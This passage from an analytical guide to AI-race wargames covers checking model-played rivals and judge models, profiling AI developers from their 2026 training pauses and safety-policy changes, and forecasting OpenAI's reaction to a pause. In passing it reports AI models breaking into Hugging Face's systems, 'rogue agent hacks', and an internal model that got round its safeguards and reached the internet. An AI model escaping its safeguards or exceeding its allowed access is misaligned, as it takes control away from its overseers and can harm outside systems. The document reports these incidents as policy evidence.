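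Human teams should play from the same starting position and with the same brief as the model, so that the organisers can compare the whole range of choices as well as the most common one. People who know the real actor should also judge the moves without knowing which came from the model. Someone should first rewrite all the moves in the same plain format, because the judges might otherwise recognise the model by its prose.

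If a second model acts as judge, it needs its own test. The organisers can swap the teams' names on the same moves to see whether its rulings change, and have a person rule on a sample of them. *Frontier Autolab* describes a test run in which a single model voiced the firm's staff and judged the results, so any blind spot could have affected both. A judge from a different developer would reduce that risk. In the simulation with real companies, older judge models had trouble with the arithmetic needed to enforce resource limits, which ordinary software does reliably.

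A model that fails these tests can still help a person playing the rival. Panda and Reddie suggest using language models as assistants that help human players think through an adversary's likely responses. In the pause exercise, the model could give the person playing China five possible reactions, including some the player hadn't considered. A player who knows the country would then choose among them.

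## Building a rival's profile from what it has done

To choose a believable reaction, a player has to know how the rival has behaved before. Much of AI companies' behaviour is now public. During 2026 the leading developers paused training, delayed a new model, rewrote their safety policies, and signed or ignored agreements. A designer can collect one rival's past actions in a profile and use it to estimate what that rival would do in the exercise.

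### What goes into a profile

Companies have analysed their competitors this way for decades. The economist Michael Porter set out the standard method in *Competitive Strategy* (1980). The analyst studies a competitor's goals, its assumptions about itself and its industry, its current strategy, and its capabilities. The aim is to work out whether it is content with its position, what it will probably do next, where it is vulnerable, and what would provoke the strongest retaliation. In *Business War Games* (2008), Benjamin Gilad has managers analyse a competitor under Porter's headings and then play the part of that competitor. Gilad also looks for blind spots, meaning beliefs that a competitor's managers have stopped questioning.

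Porter's headings suit AI developers well, especially the one about assumptions. In RAND's model of the race, whether a country should hold back depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to do the same. But an analyst who studies a soap manufacturer can learn from published accounts and years of price changes, whereas AI developers hide their progress and have rarely had to respond to a competitor's pause. Their leaders also claim aims besides profit, and governments may overrule them. For an AI exercise, it makes sense to expand Porter's four headings to six:

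- **Aims:** what the developer wants, and what it has given up to get it.
- **Resources:** its chips, money and staff, and which of them is scarcest.
- **Beliefs about others:** whether it expects competitors to slow down, cheat or overtake it.
- **Who decides:** which people can stop a training run or a release.
- **Public commitments:** what it has promised, and how it could get out of the promise.
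- **Past reactions:** what it did when competitors moved, and how soon.

Each entry needs a date, a source and a confidence level. A simple rule is to give high confidence to actions that outsiders could observe, medium confidence to the company's own account of its plans and motives, and low confidence to the analyst's own inferences.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Frontier developers publish safety policies that tie safeguards to their models' capabilities. Some of these policies let the developer weaken a safeguard if competitors don't use it.

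OpenAI added such a clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Even then, it must keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

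A designer can turn this clause into a trigger. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a competitor releases a dangerous model with safeguards rated 4. OpenAI could then lower its own, but only to a level above 4. If every developer had the same clause, the others could all end up just above the least careful one, so a careless company can matter in an exercise even if it never takes the lead. The clause doesn't apply when a competitor becomes more careful, so it doesn't help much in predicting how OpenAI would react to a pause.

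OpenAI may also change the clause. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company was rewriting the framework in August, and that its new monitoring added about 20% to its computing costs. At the end of September, in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still working on a framework for the safety documents it wants before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error.)

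Under its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor quotes one executive explaining that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new policy has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors", which remains in the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

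Many observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, some concluded that developers' safety commitments are worthless, and many expected Anthropic to do nothing that would interfere much with its business plans. Yet within a year of dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic had paused some training and delayed its next model. A profile based only on the written policy would have been wrong both before and after February.

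The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a broader condition than OpenAI's clause, in that the company's adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Semafor also reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

### How competitors responded to the pauses of 2026

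In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test of their hacking skills. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cites that incident and early evidence about the hacking ability of the company's next model, Astra. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while smaller runs and evaluations continued.

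In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, published the day after the announcement, Siegler (2026) compared the industry to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers have to slow down and can't overtake. Siegler noted that AI developers had no formal agreement to do the same.

About two weeks later, Anthropic revealed that it too had paused training of unreleased models. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company gave as its reason two incidents it had reported in late July, one of them during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The pause had already lasted several weeks by early September, so it may have begun before OpenAI's announcement, and a profile that records Anthropic as following OpenAI could be wrong. Some people in the industry credited both pauses to an open letter, signed by more than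 1,100 employees of four leading developers, that asked the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary.

OpenAI's example, Anthropic's own incidents and the letter could each have contributed to Anthropic's pause. The safest entry in a profile is "paused after its own incidents, at about the same time as OpenAI". Nolan calls Anthropic the second of the leading labs to reveal a pause, so Google had not announced one by then.

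By September the companies were discussing a joint slowdown. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the company might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. The next day, the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

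That month, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), also committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders with employee-like access who check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic made this promise without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI began something similar on 16 November, described in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, this time after an internal model got round its safeguards and reached the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* gives the dates of the pause as 20 September to 1 October. There seems to be no public record of a competitor pausing in response.

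On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay later the same day. They proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Lotz does not mention a similar delay by OpenAI.

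Competitors matched each other's statements within hours and each other's use of embedded evaluators within about two months, but there is no clear case of one pausing because another had. An exercise designer might reasonably assume that the more burdensome a measure is, the more slowly rivals copy it.

### What the pauses test

In the 43 recorded games of Intelligence Rising, no team delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns. The pauses of 2026 don't contradict that finding, because the companies were deciding whether to continue training, while the players were deciding whether to deploy a finished system.

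OpenAI made both kinds of decision within a month. It announced its training pause on 18 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra as the company's first model with a "Critical" level of hacking ability. With the right tools and access, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards for the model and had launched it as GPT-6 Astra by 11 September. So OpenAI paused training but still deployed a model it considered dangerous, which fits the games fairly well. The stakes were higher in the games, though, because a single unsafe system was enough for a bad ending.

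Some Intelligence Rising teams also paused before they reached the last level of the technology tree, and the real pauses resemble those more closely.

| Slowdown | What stopped | Length | After an incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Yes |
| Anthropic, summer | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Yes |
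| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Eleven days | Yes |
| Anthropic, November | The start of pretraining for one model | At least six weeks | No |

These cases show that a leading developer will stop some training for a few weeks after something goes wrong. Only Anthropic's November delay shows a developer slowing down without an incident. None of them shows whether a developer would stop for three months or hold back a finished model.

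They also give little evidence of whether rivals would exploit a pause. A rival that keeps working at full speed during a two-week pause gains at most two weeks, which is hardly worth a change of plan. A six-week pause is more tempting to exploit. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because the US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. However, Anthropic could keep improving its existing models and training methods during the pause, so it may have lost less than six weeks of progress.

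In the Intelligence Rising games, companies urged governments to take safety seriously while assigning most of their own researchers to making AI more capable. Real companies have also often urged governments to do so, but Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to safety projects. Players in the games usually didn't make that kind of move until they were close to AGI.

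### Signatures and release dates

President Macron of France launched the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, a Turkish news report, lists the first signatories.

- **Countries:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway.
- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.
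- **Other organisations:** AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero and SaferAI.

The list did not include the United States, China, Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. The Call remains open, so some of them may sign later.

Signing the Paris Call doesn't commit a company to much. Signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the Call is too weak. Suppose that 90% of the developers willing to join a real pause would sign, along with 60% of those unwilling. If an exercise designer put the chance that a company would join a pause at 50%, its signature should raise that estimate only to 60% (0.45/0.75).

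In the same example, a missing signature would lower the estimate to 20% (0.05/0.25), which is a much bigger change. But a company can have other reasons not to sign. Google signed the White House accord in September, and Siegler notes that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a standards body to test frontier models across the industry. A designer who treated Google's absence from Paris as hostility to safety rules would ignore both facts.

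Release dates are easier to collect but just as easy to misread. Four developers released five frontier models in the 24 days between 17 November and 11 December 2025, according to Zero Shot Press' *The November Revolution*. xAI's Grok 4.1 held the top score on one leaderboard for less than a day before Google's Gemini 3 beat it. In November 2026, about eight days after Anthropic released Fable 5.2, OpenAI had a model that roughly tied with it.

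Training a frontier model takes longer than eight days, so at most the later company brought forward a release it had already prepared. The timing could also be a coincidence. If four competitors each release a model every 60 days on average, at random times, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them will release a model in the eight days after any given release (1 − e^(−4×8/60)). Better evidence of a reaction would be a company moving a date it had already announced, or releasing a model before finishing its usual tests.

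### A profile of OpenAI

This profile describes OpenAI in early December 2026, for an exercise in which Anthropic is the leader and considers a three-month pause.

| Entry | What the record suggests | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims | Stay at the frontier and prepare for a share sale, without another escape by one of its models | Nolan; OpenAI on the release of Astra | Medium |
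| Resources | Probably had more compute than any other developer at the end of 2025, but too little to meet demand in September 2026 | Epoch AI; Siddiqui | High |
| Beliefs about others | Competitors may be willing to slow down, but only together | Siddiqui on Altman's idea of a joint pause | Medium |
| Who decides | Altman and Brockman speak for the company, but it isn't clear who could overrule them | Lotz | Low |
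| Public commitments | Paris Call, White House accord, outside assessors, and a safety framework with a competitor clause | Anadolu Ajansı; OpenAI on assessors; OpenAI on the clause | High that it made them, low that they would slow it down |
| Past reactions | Introduced outside assessors two months after Anthropic's promise, and answered its November delay with an essay | OpenAI; Lotz | Medium |

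OpenAI's policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also supports the entry on beliefs. It argues for combining joint action by the labs with government measures that change their incentives. But some of the evidence has more than one explanation. When Altman raised the idea of a joint pause, OpenAI was so short of compute that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A pause in training would have freed some chips for customers, so Altman's interest may be weaker evidence of OpenAI's willingness to make sacrifices than it seems.

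#### How likely OpenAI is to pause too

Suppose Anthropic stops training all models more capable than its best one for three months, and embedded evaluators confirm this. Before estimating how OpenAI would react, a forecaster should estimate how likely OpenAI is to pause anyway. OpenAI paused twice in the first eleven months of 2026, or about 0.55 times per three months. If pauses occur at random, that rate gives a 42% chance of at least one in any three-month period. But both pauses followed incidents in the same few months, and OpenAI has since tightened its controls, so 20% seems more reasonable.

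Anthropic's pause could raise that figure. OpenAI may be a matcher, which slows down when a competitor does, or a talker, which publicly supports slowing down but stops only after an incident of its own. Its adoption of outside assessors fits a matcher, while its response to Anthropic's November delay has so far fitted a talker. Suppose the chance that it's a matcher is 30%. If a matcher would announce some kind of pause 70% of the time and a talker 20%, the overall chance of an announcement is 35% (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2).

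| OpenAI's reaction within three months | Probability | Roll on a 20-sided die |
|---|---|---|
| Stops all training of more capable models for at least three months | 5% | 1 |
| Announces a shorter or narrower pause of at least two weeks | 30% | 2–7 |
| Announces no pause and doesn't publicly change its plans | 50% | 8–17 |
| Announces no pause and publicly brings forward a release or training run | 15% | 18–20 |

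The first figure is low because OpenAI wants joint action and government help, and Anthropic's pause alone would provide neither. All four probabilities are judgements, and another forecaster could read the same profile and double some of them. They are more useful than a brief describing OpenAI as "competitive but concerned about safety", because anyone who disagrees can say which number they would change.

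If Anthropic had a two-month lead, it would still be ahead after the three-month pause only if OpenAI lost more than a month of work in that time. That would happen on a roll of 1, and on a roll of 2 to 7 with some of the longer pauses. A designer who wanted the exercise to be about both companies pausing would therefore be choosing an unlikely case, and should tell the players so.

### Scoring the forecasts

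Forecasters can score a set of probabilities like this with the Brier score, which here adds up the squared errors for all four reactions. If OpenAI announces no pause and doesn't change its plans, the profile scores 0.05² + 0.30² + 0.50² + 0.15² = 0.365. If it announces a shorter pause instead, the score is 0.765.

Lower scores are better, and giving each reaction 25% would always score 0.75. The profile would do much better than that in the most likely case, and very slightly worse if OpenAI paused for a few weeks. One outcome isn't enough to tell whether the method works, and Anthropic may never announce a three-month pause, so organisers need smaller questions that will have answers soon.

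| Question | Forecast | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Will OpenAI announce a delay of at least two weeks to a frontier training run between 1 December 2026 and 31 January 2027? | 25% | A company statement |
| Will Anthropic put off pretraining its next model beyond January? | 20% | A company statement or its embedded evaluators |
| Will OpenAI's safety framework have a competitor clause on 31 March 2027? | 60% | The published text |
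| Will Google sign the Paris Call by 31 March 2027? | 10% | The updated list of signatories |

To test whether profiles help, organisers could give them to a randomly chosen half of a group of forecasters and ask everyone the same questions. If the difference between the two groups' scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions, it takes about 64 questions to distinguish an average improvement of 0.05 from chance. To get that many questions, organisers would have to ask about every major developer and run the test for a year or more.

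They should also wait before scoring the answers. Anthropic revealed its summer pause weeks after it began, so anyone who settled the question in mid-August would have recorded the wrong answer.

### Updating the profile after a new event

The table's question about OpenAI's training runs also tests whether OpenAI is a matcher. Suppose a matcher has a 50% chance of responding to Anthropic's November delay with its own by the end of January. For a talker, the chance of a delay is about 14%, which is the 20% risk of an unrelated pause in three months scaled down to two. Weighting these by the 30% chance that OpenAI is a matcher and the 70% chance that it is a talker gives the 25% in the table (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.14).

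If OpenAI announces a delay, the probability that it's a matcher rises from 30% to about 60% (0.15/0.25), and its chance of pausing in the three-month case rises from 35% to 50%. If January ends without an announcement, those probabilities fall to 20% and 30%. An announcement would change the forecast of a pause three times as much as silence would, because even a matcher would stay silent half the time.

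The reason for a delay matters too. If OpenAI announced a delay in January after another of its models had escaped, a talker would have been as likely as a matcher to do the same. The forecaster should then leave the probability that OpenAI is a matcher at about 30%, and perhaps raise the estimated chance of a pause for unrelated reasons above 20%.

### Weak points in the evidence

Companies make many of their statements for effect. Nolan observed that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be competing to appear more attentive to safety while both were reportedly preparing for trillion-dollar stock market listings. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) is open about wanting to influence competitors, and asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei, who has an obvious stake in the claim, reports that those companies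 almost always become more interested in the practice. Given that aim, an announcement like the November delay is partly directed at competitors, so a designer shouldn't treat it as a neutral statement of Anthropic's plans.

Actions that require a developer to sacrifice something are better evidence, but they are rare. OpenAI has had one clear chance to match a competitor's delay that didn't follow an incident. Even if it doesn't take that chance, Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating probabilities from small samples, gives a one-in-three chance that it will match the next such delay ((0 + 1)/(1 + 2)). This single case would be far too little evidence to conclude that OpenAI never matches such delays.

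Profiles also go out of date. Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy four times between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Leadership can change even faster. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, and he was back within five days. A profile written in between would soon have named the wrong chief executive. An organiser should check every entry again in the week before the exercise, starting with who makes the developer's decisions.

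The evidence about Chinese developers is thinner. None of them signed the Paris Call, and none has announced a training pause like OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Much of what English-speaking designers read about them comes from their competitors. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), for example, argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party. It's good evidence of what Anthropic believes about China, so it belongs in Anthropic's profile, but it's much weaker evidence of what a company like DeepSeek would do.

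No Western pause so far has tested how Beijing would respond to a longer one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the pause is serious before negotiating an international slowdown. Amodei thinks stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build AI first. The two disagree about China's likely reaction, among other things, and a six-week delay to one company's training run is unlikely to settle that question.

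A designer who still needs probabilities for a Chinese developer should make them less confident, for example by averaging the best guess with equal chances for every reaction. If the best guess for DeepSeek were the same as for OpenAI, the chance of a full matching pause would rise from 5% to 15%, and the chance of carrying on without a public change would fall from 50% to about 38%. A Chinese-speaking analyst could then reduce some of that uncertainty by reading the company's own papers, job advertisements and interviews.
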